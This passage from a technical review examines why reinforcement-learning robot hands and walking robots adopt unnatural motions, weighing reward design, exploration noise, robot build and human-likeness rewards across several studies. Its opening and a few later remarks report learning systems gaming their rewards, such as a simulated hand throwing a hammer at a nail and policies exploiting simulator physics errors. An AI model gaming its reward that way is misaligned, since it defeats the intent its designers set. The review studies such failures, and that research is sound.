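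Rewards can also fail more thoroughly than Popov's did. In an essay on the difficulties of reinforcement learning, Irpan (2018) retells a story about a simulated robot hand that had to hammer in a nail. The reward measured how far the nail had gone in, so the hand punched the nail instead of picking up the hammer. After the researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, the hand picked it up and threw it at the nail. Irpan heard this second-hand and saw no video, so it is weaker evidence than Popov's own report. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers involved. Exploited rewards are still common among the 26 accounts, but a hand-picked collection cannot show how often they occur.

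### How a search can miss the natural motion

Irpan thought reward hacking was the exception and that learners much more often settled on a poor solution because they had explored badly. For example, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for running speed, learned in one run to move along on its back. Irpan guessed that it first learned to fall forward because that was better than standing still, then to turn the fall into a flip, and finally to push itself along upside down because that was easier than getting back on its feet.

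This was a practitioner's judgment about the algorithms of 2018, not a count, but policies for robot hands still get stuck in similar ways. Abuelsamen describes RotateIt, a method for turning objects in the hand, whose reward includes a rotation penalty. If the penalty applies from the start, the policy learns only to hold the object still. If it starts at zero and grows during training, the policy learns to turn the object. The final reward function is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the path the search took.

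A better grip can be hard to find because it may require several fingers to change at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an odd grip returns 100 and a natural one returns 120. Switching from the odd grip to the natural one requires moving both the thumb and the index finger. If only one moves, the hand often drops the ball and the return is 60.

Let random exploration move each finger to its new position in 10% of attempts, independently of the other. When the thumb moves, the index finger usually stays where it was, so the average return is

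$$0.9 \times 60 + 0.1 \times 120 = 66$$

When the thumb stays, the average is $0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 60 = 96$. The policy gradient therefore pushes the thumb back to the odd grip, and likewise the index finger. More attempts would not help, since they would only give a more precise estimate of an average that favours the odd grip.

In another case, the fingers tend to move together. The thumb still moves in 10% of attempts, but the index finger moves with it in 80% of those. Moving the thumb then returns $0.8 \times 120 + 0.2 \times 60 = 108$ on average, while leaving it alone returns about 99. The gradient now points towards the natural grip, although the rewards for all the grips are unchanged.

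Chiappa, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a related weakness of independent noise. Some muscles bend the elbow and others straighten it, so independent random changes to them partly cancel. In their simple model with one muscle of each kind, noise that makes one muscle pull harder while the other relaxes produces twice as much variance in the elbow's acceleration as independent noise does. The arm therefore explores a wider range of movements with the same amount of noise in each muscle.

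The Lattice method adds noise inside the policy network, so that muscles the network has learned to use together also vary together. On simulated tasks with a human hand and arm, it earned more reward than standard noise in most cases and found policies that used 20–60% less energy. At least some of the wasted effort in the policies trained with standard noise therefore came from the search. Most robot hands have motors instead of opposed muscles, but independent noise can partly cancel in them too, for example when one finger joint bends while the next straightens.

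### EigenDEXplore changes only the noise

The most direct evidence that the search missed a better motion is that changing the noise replaced the three-finger tool pinch with an ordinary grasp. Gupta and colleagues designed the new noise, EigenDEXplore, to make human-like combinations of joint movements more common during practice.

They start from 100,000 hours of video that people recorded from their own point of view while using their hands. After converting the hand poses into joint angles for a particular robot hand, they apply principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of joints that account for most of the variation. One such combination might close all the fingers together. For the Sharpa hand, which has 22 joints, nine combinations account for 90% of the variance. These combinations form the rows of a matrix $E$. During training, the hand receives the joint command

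$$q^* = a_q + \sigma_q \odot \eta_q + E^\top(\sigma_e \odot \eta_e)$$

Here $a_q$ is the policy's command, $\eta_q$ and $\eta_e$ are vectors of independent random numbers, $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_e$ set the sizes of the two kinds of noise, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The middle term disturbs each joint separately, while the last term disturbs combinations of joints. At first, the last term's disturbances are larger along the combinations that vary most in people. After training, the robot uses $a_q$ without noise and no longer needs $E$.

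Gupta and colleagues start EigenDEXplore with the same total noise as ordinary training, divided equally between the two terms. If the separate noise is equal across joints, EigenDEXplore puts about 70% of its variance into the nine human combinations, compared with about $9/22 = 41\%$ in ordinary training. The other 30% or so goes into movements outside these combinations, which a task may require even if people seldom make them.

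Human data could also help by changing what the policy commands, so Gupta and colleagues compared four schemes. The last column gives the number of values the policy outputs for the Sharpa hand.

| Scheme | The policy commands | The noise disturbs | Values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-Space | single joints | single joints | 22 |
| Eigen-Space | human combinations | human combinations | 9 |
| Eigen-Residual | both | both | 31 |
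| EigenDEXplore | single joints | both | 22 |

The researchers tested the schemes in the adapted SimToolReal set-up, where the hand moves a tool through a series of target poses. After 9 billion simulation steps, EigenDEXplore had earned the highest reward and reached an average of 10.6 targets in a row over five random seeds, compared with 7.9 for Joint-Space. The researchers then continued one run of each scheme to 60 billion steps while requiring greater precision. EigenDEXplore finished at 14.1 targets, Eigen-Residual at 12.0 and Joint-Space at 4.9. Eigen-Space lost its early lead over Joint-Space, which suggests that human combinations help a hand find good motions but restrict it too much when they are its only commands.

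The second test was DeXtreme, in which a 16-joint Allegro hand turns a large cube to one orientation after another. EigenDEXplore averaged 12.3 successes in a row, and Joint-Space averaged 8.8. Eigen-Space did poorly, probably because turning a large cube takes finger positions that are rare in human recordings. On real hardware, EigenDEXplore raised the cube average from 8.45 to 11.90 over 40 trials per method. On the real tool tasks, the EigenDEXplore policy completed 82% of the prescribed motion, compared with 33% for the pinching policy.

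Two other results also suggest that search was the obstacle. In a two-handed task, noise made little difference in most cases when training included extra rewards for motion and contact, and simulated help in moving the object. When the only reward was for moving the object correctly, EigenDEXplore raised the tracking score for a box from 0.46 to 0.80 with Allegro hands. In the example Gupta and colleagues show, the Joint-Space policy never touched the box. The extra rewards and help apparently made up for poor exploration.

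Gupta and colleagues also replaced the human combinations with random ones of the same strength, using a related method that optimizes one movement at a time. The random combinations did worse than independent noise. Varying joints together therefore helps only if they vary in useful ways, which the human recordings supplied.

A failed search best explains this case, because better exploration produced both a more ordinary grasp and a higher score. The human data did not enter the reward in these comparisons. The ordinary grasp should therefore have scored lower if the reward had favoured the pinch over every natural grip, and about the same if the grips had been tied.

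The evidence about the grip is weaker than the evidence about performance. Gupta and colleagues described the grasps but did not score how natural they looked. They compared one policy from each method, and another seed might have produced a different grip. Better arm movement or steadier control after the grasp may also have contributed to the higher return. And since the noise came from human motion, it could have steered the hand towards a human-looking grip even where several grips would have earned the same return.

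A better search does not always lead to more natural motion. Skalse and colleagues mention later work in which improved optimization taught HalfCheetah to cartwheel so successfully that it broke the simulator. The search that left the robot on its back had missed a better way to move, but the best way anyone has found is not a normal run.

### What each explanation predicts

A researcher could distinguish these explanations by scoring a policy that does the task naturally under the original reward and comparing its return with the odd policy's. The researcher could then continue ordinary training from the natural policy to see whether its motion changes.

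The natural policy has to be good at the task. If it drops the ball more often, its return will be lower for a reason unrelated to how natural it looks. In the ball task, a copy of a slow human movement could lose hundreds of points just because it is slow, even if a fast natural movement would lose none. The fairest comparison uses the best natural policy the researcher can train, and treats returns as equal if they differ by less than the margin $\varepsilon$.

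Comparing returns gives stronger evidence than continuing the training. A natural policy may have a lower return than the odd one and still not change with more training, because it is stuck in its own grip, as the odd policy may have been. It may also have a higher return than the odd policy and then turn into something stranger with a higher return still, as the cartwheeling robot suggests. Apart from these cases, the explanations predict the following.

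| Explanation | Return of the natural policy compared with the odd one | If training continues from the natural policy |
|---|---|---|
| The reward leaves the motion undecided | about equal | stays natural or wanders without a consistent direction |
| The reward favours the odd motion | lower | drifts towards the odd motion |
| The search missed the natural motion | higher | stays natural |

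## The view that human likeness is the wrong standard for a robot hand

Human likeness may be the wrong standard for a robot hand, although the explanations so far for unnatural motion assume it is the right one. A robot hand may have four fingers instead of five, fingers much longer than a person's, or a joint where a person has none. A human grip may be a bad grip for such a hand, in which case the odd motion is the right one.

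If a hand with long fingers holds a plate more securely by clipping it between two of them than by pinching it as a person would, the natural policy earns a lower return than the odd one. The same would happen if the reward favoured a harmful motion, so we can't distinguish the two cases by comparing returns. We also have to check whether the odd motion works on the real machine and whether it is acceptable in the ways that the reward does not measure.

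### Human grips that emerged without demonstrations

OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* is now history as a record of what robot hands can do. It still matters here because its reward ignored the fingers completely. A Shadow hand had a block in its palm and had to turn it to one target orientation after another. If $d_t$ is the angle in radians between the block's orientation and the target, each step of training paid

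$$r_t = d_t - d_{t+1}$$

with 5 more for every target reached and 20 less for dropping the block. Over a quarter turn towards the target, these differences add up to $\pi/2 \approx 1.57$ before discounting, whichever fingers do the turning.

The policies nevertheless learned six types of grip that people use. They pinched the block between fingertips or finger pads, held it in precision grips with three, four or five digits, and wrapped the whole hand around it in a power grip. They also held the block between two fingers and let it pivot, usually using the last segment of the finger, as adults do. Young children tend to use segments nearer the palm.

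The policies found these grips without being shown them, so the grips are probably good ways to hold something between a thumb and fingers, and not just human habits. The Shadow hand is laid out roughly like a human hand, and the penalty of 20 for a drop strongly discourages letting go. On this view, how closely a robot hand moves like a human hand should depend on how closely it is built like one. The policies' preference for the little finger, which has an extra joint in the Shadow hand, fits that pattern.

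Locking the extra joint in the simulator and retraining with several seeds would test whether the joint explains this preference. If the preference moved to the index or middle finger, the hand's build would be the likely cause. If the policy still used the little finger, chance or the way the policy explored would become more plausible explanations.

### Copying the hand or copying the result

*Retargeting* means converting recorded human hand motion into joint angles for a robot hand. *DexMachina* (Mandi, Hou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. Kinematic retargeting copies the poses of the human hand as closely as the robot's joints allow. Functional retargeting reproduces what happened to the object, and the robot may use its fingers differently if that works better.

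Their recordings show people using both hands on objects with moving parts, such as a notebook or a waffle iron. At each step, the task reward compares the object with the recording:

$$r_{\text{task}} = e^{-\beta_p d_p}\, e^{-\beta_r d_r}\, e^{-\beta_h d_h}$$

Here $d_p$, $d_r$ and $d_h$ are the errors in position, rotation and hinge angle, and the $\beta$ values set how strictly the reward penalizes each one. Because the factors are multiplied, a policy can't get a high reward if any one error is large. If a notebook is in nearly the right place and orientation but its cover is at the wrong angle, the factors might be 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, and the reward for that step is only 0.081.

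Mandi and colleagues first replayed the kinematic poses on the robot hands in simulation. The motions looked much like the human ones but only lifted each object slightly. They then compared three ways of training, using four hand models and seven recordings, with five random seeds for each combination.

The task reward alone worked reasonably well on short recordings but not on long ones. Adding rewards for matching the person's hand motion and points of contact helped on some tasks but not consistently. Keeping all these rewards and adding a curriculum, which starts with an easier version of the task, almost always gave the best results. At first, virtual springs pull the object along its recorded path, so the hands can practise the whole sequence without dropping it. As the policy's rewards pass set thresholds, the springs weaken and the hands have to move the object themselves. The rewards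 for copying the person carry much less weight than the task reward, so a policy can depart from the recording where copying would interfere with the task.

In a long task with a notebook, the XHands followed the demonstrator, with the left hand holding the notebook up and the right closing the cover. The Inspire hands, which are smaller and have fewer motorized joints, worked together to steady the notebook and close the cover.

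The Inspire hand's two-handed method is better evidence that a robot's body influences how it moves than an odd grip learned under a reward that ignores the fingers. The policy presumably gave up some reward for copying the person, so a simple tie between equally rewarded motions doesn't explain its choice. Either the two-handed method gained more task reward than it lost in imitation reward, or training missed a way for this hand to do what the person did. The hand's size and missing joints make the first explanation more likely, but Mandi and colleagues did not test this by training the policy further from a human-like start.

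A hand's appearance was also a poor guide to how it should move. Mandi and colleagues observed that the less actuated hands looked more human but learned less human-like strategies than bigger, more capable ones. The Allegro hand, which looks less human, did surprisingly well because its long fingers held objects steadily. These observations come from simulation, and nobody scored how human-like each strategy was.

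All the trained policies in these comparisons started from the person's recorded wrist motion and learned corrections to it. An earlier experiment suggests that the wrist is the part worth copying. In *Object-Centric Dexterous Manipulation from Human Motion Data*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained two simulated Shadow hands to follow human wrist motions and used reinforcement learning to control the fingers. The hands completed an average of 72% of the object's path across nine objects. With an extra reward for matching human fingertips, the average fell to 46%, and completion dropped for every object. When the policy had to learn the arm and fingers together without human wrist motion, the average was 21%.

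Chen and colleagues say the fingertip reward did harm because robot hands differ from human hands. That is plausible, although the Shadow hand, with its five fingers, is closer to a human hand than most robot hands are. A reward that gave the fingertips less weight might have done less harm.

### One video and a starting pose

A robot can learn from even less human motion. *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap with Sim-to-Real RL using One Human Demonstration* (Lum, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents Human2Sim2Robot, a method that takes two things from a single video. The first is the path of the object, which defines the reward. At each step, the reward rises as three points attached to the object get closer to their positions in the recording.

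The second is the pose of the person's hand just before the object starts to move. The program fits the robot's knuckle and fingertips to this pose and starts practice attempts near it. After that, no part of the reward function rewards the fingers for following the person's motion.

Lum and colleagues ran the trained policies on a real arm with an Allegro hand, in seven tasks with a snack box, a pitcher and a plate. They tested each method ten times per task. Human2Sim2Robot outperformed a plain replay of the converted human motion by 67%, a replay adjusted for the object's starting position by 55%, and a policy trained to imitate 30 such adjusted replays by 68%.

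These margins overstate the case against human motion. The replays could not react when something slipped, and errors in estimating the person's hand pose affected all three rivals. Lum and colleagues ran a fairer test in simulation, on the hardest plate task, by keeping their method and adding a reward for following the person's fingertips throughout. The policy learned more slowly and gained no substantial advantage. Copying the fingers was therefore unnecessary for this task, but it didn't prevent success.

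The plate task also produced an odd grip. The person lifted the plate with the little and ring fingers before taking hold of it. The much larger Allegro hand tilted the plate up with its ring finger, then gripped it between the middle and index fingers. It did this even though it started from a human pose and its control scheme moved the fingers in five combinations intended to give human-like grasps.

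Lum and colleagues see the clip as an adaptation to the robot's build, but they found that small changes in the starting pose could lead to very different strategies. If the hand's build allowed only one good grip, the starting pose should matter less. More likely, the Allegro hand can hold a plate in several ways, and the starting pose helps determine which one the robot learns.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Dex-One2Many*, leave the choice of grip open from the start. Their method reduces one human video to a list of relations that must come about in order. To sweep up a toy, for example, the hand must hold the brush, the brush must touch the toy, and the toy must end up in the dustpan. They used the same lists to train policies for four arm-and-hand combinations, which averaged between 94.6% and 96.8% success over five tasks in simulation. Different hands used different types of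 grasp for the same plush toy, and a single hand also changed its grasp when the toy was in a different place.

The policies' training started many attempts with the hand already holding the object in one of many grasps computed for its shape, so the variety came partly from those grasps. Still, the freedom helped on a real robot when objects started or had to end up in places that the video did not show. The policies succeeded in 60–85% of those trials, while two methods that followed the recorded hand or object motion more closely never exceeded 15%.

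Some work still uses human hand shapes as a guide. *HandMimicX* (2026) describes a policy that is rewarded mainly for moving the object to target poses, but also for matching the demonstrated finger pose. The finger-pose reward is meant to keep the hand in physically plausible configurations, which is a more modest aim than making it look human.

### Safety and wear still need their own terms

These arguments weaken the case for human likeness as a general goal. Safety and wear matter just as much, because a grip that suits the shape of a robot's hand can still overload its joints.

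In OpenAI's experiment, the policies found many human grips, but hardware breakage was one of the main obstacles. The joint that tilts the wrist up and down broke most often, probably because it carries the largest load, and the hand often dropped the block while tilting it downwards. OpenAI therefore locked the joint and trained a policy further with it locked. This policy handled the block more deliberately and frequently used many of the human grips.

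On the real hand, the median number of successful turns in a row rose from 13 with the wrist free to 28.5 with it locked, over ten trials for each policy. In simulation, the two policies averaged almost the same, 43.4 and 44.2 turns respectively. A designer who looked only at the simulated score would have had no reason to lock the wrist. OpenAI ran the real trials at different times, with repairs in between, so the condition of the hand may explain part of the gain.

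The simulator also left out the Shadow hand's tendons and applied torque directly to the joints. A policy trained in it could adapt to the number and arrangement of the joints but not to tendon wear. The claim that an odd motion suits the robot's body therefore holds only to the extent that the simulation matches that body. Some of Lum and colleagues' failures came from such a mismatch, because their policies had learned to exploit friction that the simulator modeled incorrectly.

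Designers who now leave the motion to the policy often handle these risks separately. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SimDuoReal*, trained one policy for two robot arms with hands, using a reward for moving objects to target poses and having the right hand touch the right part. The policy learned to pick up objects, adjust its grip and pass them from hand to hand without any recorded motion to follow. It succeeded in 61 of 80 real trials, in tasks that included scanning barcodes and cooking. Its reward has the form

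$$r_t = \left(r_t^{\text{object}} - r_t^{\text{vel}}\right) r_t^{\text{pen}}$$

where $r_t^{\text{object}}$ collects the terms about the objects and contacts, $r_t^{\text{vel}}$ penalizes joint speed, and $r_t^{\text{pen}}$ is a factor that shrinks when the arms and hands come too close to each other.

Multiplying the reward by a safety factor has an advantage over subtracting a small penalty. In the ball task, a hand that snatched the ball could earn hundreds of extra points for speed, far more than a penalty of 20 would take away. If a near-collision halved the reward instead, the policy could not offset the loss so easily, because the loss would grow with the reward at the time.

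Lee and colleagues take some of the safety rules out of the reward. Their policy outputs target speeds for the palm and fingertips, and a separate controller converts these into joint speeds while enforcing speed limits and avoiding collisions. The operator can tighten the limits without retraining the policy. In one demonstration on the real robot, the controller prevented a hardware failure. Recordings of people may show something about safety and wear, but a human hand has different weak points, so such limits have to come from knowledge of the machine.

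### When human likeness is part of the task

Although a robot hand can close a notebook in any way that works, it has to greet someone with a gesture that person recognizes. Christen, Stevšić and Hilliges (2019), in *Demonstration-Guided Deep Reinforcement Learning of Control Policies for Dexterous Human-Robot Interaction*, trained a simulated Shadow hand to shake hands, clap hands and touch index fingers with another hand. One version of the reward specified only the final pose and contacts, taken from recordings of people, and penalized large commands. The other also rewarded the hand for imitating the recorded motion leading to that pose.

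The imitation reward did not significantly change how often the policies succeeded, judged by which parts of the hand made contact. Christen and colleagues then showed 116 people pairs of videos, one from a policy trained with the imitation reward and one from a policy trained without it. People rated which looked more natural on a scale from −2 (strongly prefer without) to 2 (strongly prefer with).

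| Interaction | Preferred without imitation | Both the same | Preferred with imitation | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake | 31% | 15% | 54% | 0.26 |
| Hand clap | 2% | 3% | 94% | 1.44 |
| Finger touch | 21% | 54% | 25% | 0.07 |
| Handshake, jerky imitation | 66% | 13% | 21% | −0.64 |
| Hand clap, jerky imitation | 8% | 13% | 79% | 1.00 |

The imitation reward improved the hand clap most because people make a characteristic movement before their hands meet, and the policy trained without imitation left that movement out. A reward for the final contact cannot produce it, however well the policy optimizes that reward. For the finger touch, the direct path already looked about as natural as the imitated one, so the imitation reward made little difference.

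Imitating a recorded human motion did not always make the robot hand look more human. When the hand started far from the recorded path, the imitation reward could produce jerky movement. For the handshake, most raters preferred the version without that reward. For the hand clap, they accepted the jerkiness to keep the characteristic movement.

The raters watched videos of one simulated hand interacting with another, and nobody physically shook hands with the robot. Christen and colleagues report that the forces on the other hand were in the range of a normal handshake, but they did not study those forces in detail or how readily the robot hand would yield to a person's grip.

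## Whether natural and odd motions earn the same reward

To find out whether a natural motion earns as much reward as an odd one, we need at least each policy's return and a measure of something the reward leaves out, such as energy use or how human the motion looks. Studies of robot hands rarely report both. The most precise figures come from walking robots. They have a similar problem because a reward for moving at the right speed does not depend on how the legs move.

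### A walking robot and 4.5 seconds of dog

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, trained a four-legged robot in simulation to follow commands for speed and turning. At each step, the task reward was

$$r^g = w^v e^{-\lVert v^{\text{cmd}} - v\rVert} + w^\omega e^{-|\omega^{\text{cmd}} - \omega|}$$

where $v$ is the robot's velocity over the ground, $\omega$ is its turning rate, "cmd" marks the commanded values, and $w^v$ and $w^\omega$ are fixed weights. Both terms are largest when the robot moves exactly as commanded.

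One policy learned from this task reward alone. A second learned from the task reward and 13 hand-written style terms, most of which penalize faults such as high torque, hard contacts and sudden changes of command. A third learned from the task reward and a *style reward*, a learned term that rewards motion that resembles a set of recorded motions. The researchers used 4.5 seconds of recordings of a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning, and converted them to the robot's joints.

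The style reward comes from a second neural network, the discriminator $D$. It receives two consecutive states of the body, and its training pushes the output towards 1 if they come from the dog and towards −1 if they come from the robot. The robot then earns

$$r^s = \max\left[0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D-1)^2\right]$$

A step earns 1 if the discriminator classifies it as the dog's ($D=1$), 0.75 if the discriminator is undecided ($D=0$), and 0 if the step is clearly the robot's ($D=-1$). The total reward is $0.35\,r^g + 0.65\,r^s$. The discriminator keeps training alongside the policy, so the robot has to match finer and finer details. But the discriminator scores one step at a time, so the robot doesn't have to follow the recording in order and can move at speeds that the recording does not contain.

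Escontrela and colleagues measured each policy's average speed and its cost of transport, which is mechanical power divided by the product of weight and speed. A lower value means the robot uses less energy to carry its weight a given distance.

| Commanded speed (m/s) | Speed, task reward only | Speed, written terms | Speed, dog style | Cost, task reward only | Cost, written terms | Cost, dog style |
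|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 14.03 | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 8.00 | 1.37 | 0.93 |
| 1.2 | 1.22 | 1.28 | 1.11 | 6.05 | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| 1.6 | 1.61 | 1.67 | 1.52 | 5.18 | 1.41 | 1.12 |

The policy trained on only the task reward moved by vibrating its legs violently against the ground. It tracked the commanded speed well but used about 13 times as much energy as the dog-like policy at 0.4 m/s and nearly five times as much at 1.6 m/s.

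We can estimate from the average speeds how much task reward the natural gait gave up. At 1.6 m/s, the vibrating robot was off by 0.01 m/s and would earn $e^{-0.01} \approx 0.99$ of the speed term, while the dog-like robot was off by 0.08 m/s and would earn about 0.92. At 0.4 m/s, they would earn about 0.98 and 0.96. The two gaits would earn nearly the same task reward, with slightly more for the odd one, though their energy use differs enormously. This mostly supports the view that the reward leaves the motion undecided, though the reward also seems slightly misspecified.

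The task reward may favor odd motions less than it appears to. The dog-like policy had 65% of its reward weight on style, so giving up some tracking accuracy for style could raise its total reward. Nobody trained it further on the task reward alone to see whether a natural gait could track as well as the vibrating one. At 0.4 m/s, the policy with hand-written reward terms tracked the command as well as the vibrating policy with about a ninth of the energy, so good tracking at that speed does not require vibration.

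The vibrating gait also exploited errors in the simulator's physics, and the researchers considered it too violent to try on the real robot. Its return in simulation therefore overstates how well it would do the task. Two motions can earn nearly the same reward in the simulator even if only one of them would work outside it.

### How natural a motion can be without losing the task

The weights in the dog experiment decided how much accuracy the robot traded for style. Wen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality*, instead set a limit on the loss and make the motion as natural as possible within it:

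$$\max_\pi\; v^s(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad v^g(\pi) \ge \alpha\, v^{g*}$$

Here $v^s$ is the expected style return, $v^g$ is the expected task return, and $v^{g*}$ is the best task return found so far. With $\alpha = 0.95$, the policy's task return may fall up to 5% below that best value. In effect, the method searches for the most natural policy among the near-optimal ones.

The program first trains on the task reward alone to estimate $v^{g*}$, and raises the estimate whenever a later policy does better. During training, it also gives the task reward more weight when the task return falls below the limit, and the style reward more weight when the return is above it.

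Wen and colleagues tested this on a four-legged robot and a simulated humanoid, with five seeds per task. The policies earned about as much task reward as policies trained on the task alone, and their motion was closer to the recordings. Policies trained with a fixed 50% weight on style imitated the recordings well but failed on stairs and stepping stones. Natural gaits therefore reduce task reward only slightly if training protects task performance, which again suggests that the task reward does little to determine the gait.

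On a real ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, the natural gait lowered mechanical work per run by 14.5%, from 1,337 to 1,143 joules. The saving is uncertain because the standard deviations were 515 and 450 joules. It is also far smaller than the differences between the vibrating and dog-like gaits in 2022, probably because Wen and colleagues' task reward already penalized torque, joint acceleration and power. The 2022 results fit this explanation, since the dog style saved only 21–32% compared with the policy that had written reward terms. A few sensible penalties can apparently remove most of the waste in walking, leaving a smaller gain for the recorded motion.

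Wen and colleagues also tested a case where style and task conflict. A robot arm had to reach a target, but the demonstrations followed a needlessly wavy path. With $\alpha = 1$, the arm did not follow the demonstrations. It adopted some of the waviness at $\alpha = 0.9$ and all of it at $\alpha = 0.8$. Varying $\alpha$ in this way measures how much task return a robot loses by adopting a style.

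### Two-handed tasks judged by people

The most informative older study of robot hands compares success rates with human judgments. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023), Ding, Chen and colleagues trained simulated Shadow hands on 20 tasks, most of which needed two hands, such as twisting off a bottle cap or catching a thrown object. The dense rewards depended on the object's distance from its goal and, in many tasks, the hands' distance from the places to grasp. They also penalized large commands.

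For each task, Ding and colleagues trained ten policies with different random seeds. Five people then watched pairs of videos and chose the more human-like motion, or said they were unsure. From about 1,000 comparisons per round, a neural network learned to give each motion a score $r_{\text{HF}}$. When people preferred motion $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$, training reduced the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_{\text{HF}}(\tau_1) - r_{\text{HF}}(\tau_2)\big)$$

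where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a difference in score into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a person prefers $\tau_1$, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. The network received only the hand's joint positions and commands over a third of a second. It could therefore judge the fingers in any task, but it had no information about whether they were doing the task well.

The researchers added this score to the task reward, fine-tuned the policies, and repeated the whole cycle four times. They dropped three tasks that were too hard. They then had the same five people compare the tuned policies with the original ones on the 17 remaining tasks and four new ones. The table gives the results overall and for four individual tasks.

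| Task | Prefer tuned policy | Prefer original | Success, original | Success, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 training tasks | 35.7% | 13.4% | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Four new tasks | 24.9% | 13.0% | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Pulling the cap off a pen | 74% | 0% | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| Opening a door outwards | 48% | 15% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Handing over an object | 55% | 3% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Grasping and placing an object | 26% | 29% | 0.82 | 0.61 |

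People were unsure in 50.9% of the comparisons on training tasks and 62.1% on new ones. When they expressed a preference on the training tasks, they chose the tuned policy about 73% of the time. The percentage for each individual task is based on only about 30 judgments.

The overall success rate fell by 0.08 on the training tasks, which could mean that the original rewards favoured odd motions. But much of the drop comes from a one-handed task whose success rate fell from 0.98 to 0.40. Without this task, the average falls from 0.53 to 0.48. The 0.98 is printed with a standard deviation of 0.94, which is impossible for a rate between 0 and 1, so the 0.94 is probably a misprint or a different measure.

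Only some of the tasks suggest that natural and odd motions earn the same reward. In the door task, people clearly preferred the tuned motion and the success rate stayed the same, as we would expect if the original reward didn't favor either kind of motion. The object handover task shows almost the same pattern. In grasping and placing, the tuned policy succeeded less often and its motion didn't look any better, so that result may only show that the extra reward term interfered with the task.

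With the pen, the natural motion also succeeded more often, which suggests that the original search had missed a better policy. Another comparison in the same paper supports this, although success rates varied widely between seeds. Without any human judgments, ordinary training reached 75% success on the pen task, while training that pushed the ten policies apart reached 89%. This also suggests that a hand could do better without becoming more human-like, so the natural motion may not have caused the gain in the first comparison.

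All these comparisons use success rates, and two policies with equal success could still earn different returns. On three tasks, Ding and colleagues also tracked the task reward during fine-tuning and found that it rose along with the score for human likeness. This suggests that moving like a human and earning task reward did not conflict much on those tasks, although further training on the task reward alone might also have raised that reward.

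One of the discarded tasks, swinging a cup, shows a limit of this kind of fine-tuning. The policies never swung the cup in a human-like way, even with suitable starting poses and careful reward design. The judges could only choose among unnatural motions, so the network could not learn from their choices what a natural one looked like.

### Whether different seeds find different motions

Ding and colleagues remark that policies trained from different seeds are likely to "collapse to very few modes or a single mode" of behaviour. If many motions earned the same reward and the choice among them were random, these policies should move differently. The remark therefore counts against random choice and suggests that the optimizer is biased and may reach the same easily found motion every time, although a small difference in reward could have the same effect.

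To get more varied policies, the researchers added a term that discouraged each new policy from giving the same commands as earlier ones. With this term, the average distance between the ten policies' movements rose from 53.0 to 58.7 when handing over an object, from 53.8 to 57.3 in a catching task, and from 77.9 to 78.4 with the pen. These gains are small, so either the seeds alone had already produced fairly varied motions or the added term did not help much. The remark about collapse is therefore an observation by experienced researchers that their own measurements neither confirm nor refute.

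Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025), in *Trajectory First*, looked for variety more directly. They trained sets of policies for a robot arm, with the policies in each set made to differ as much as possible while still doing the task nearly as well as the best known policy. *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (2021) had formally stated this goal as maximizing diversity while requiring every policy to earn at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best return. A smaller $\alpha$ allows more policies and more diversity.

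In one task, the arm had to press a button and could use any part of its body. With a standard method, the five policies in a set often all used the same part. That part changed from one random seed to another, so chance affected the result, contrary to what Ding and colleagues observed in hands. But once a run had found one way to press the button, it did not find another, even with an explicit reward for being different.

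Braun and colleagues overcame this by searching over whole movements first. Their program describes each movement as a smooth curve with a few control points, so moving these points slightly can change the whole movement. It collects movements that work well but differ from each other, then trains policies from them. Across four tasks, the resulting sets were 1.5 times as diverse as those of the best competing method, with similar task performance.

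This result supports two explanations. Several different ways to do a task were near-optimal, so the reward did not single out one of them. The ordinary search also could not move between them, so the outcome depended on the first workable motion it found. The four tasks were maze navigation, button pressing, cube pushing, and cube flipping, and none used a multi-fingered hand. Such a hand can touch an object in more ways, which probably makes both effects stronger.

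### Why penalties on effort may fail

Odd motions often waste effort, so penalties for torque and energy are an obvious alternative to human judgments. Ding and colleagues tested such penalties on four tasks, with five seeds each. They penalized the square of the joint torques and the energy used, and scaled both penalties to the size of the task reward.

| Task | Success, original reward | Success, human judgments added | Success, effort penalties added |
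|---|---|---|---|
| Catching | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Handing over an object | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Bottle cap | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| Pen | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

The penalties reduced unnecessary movement, but they also made the hands stiff. In the bottle-cap task, the fingers stayed almost straight and never got the cap off. The motion still looked odd in other tasks, with fingers twisted in the catching task and strangely stretched in the pen task. Low effort and human likeness are therefore different preferences, and rewarding one does not necessarily produce the other.

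The zero success rate on the bottle cap does not rule out success with gentle motion. Ding and colleagues report only one setting of the penalties, and a weaker one might have worked. The penalties may also have stopped the hand from exploring. A hand that has not yet learned to turn the cap is penalized for every attempt and gains little reward from it, so keeping still can be the best policy it has found.

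Braun and colleagues saw a similar failure when they greatly increased the penalty for collisions in the button task. Policies from the standard method avoided touching anything and earned almost nothing. Policies that started from the collected movements all pressed the button under the same reward, so good policies still existed, but the standard method had failed to find them.

### Equal on flat ground, different on steps

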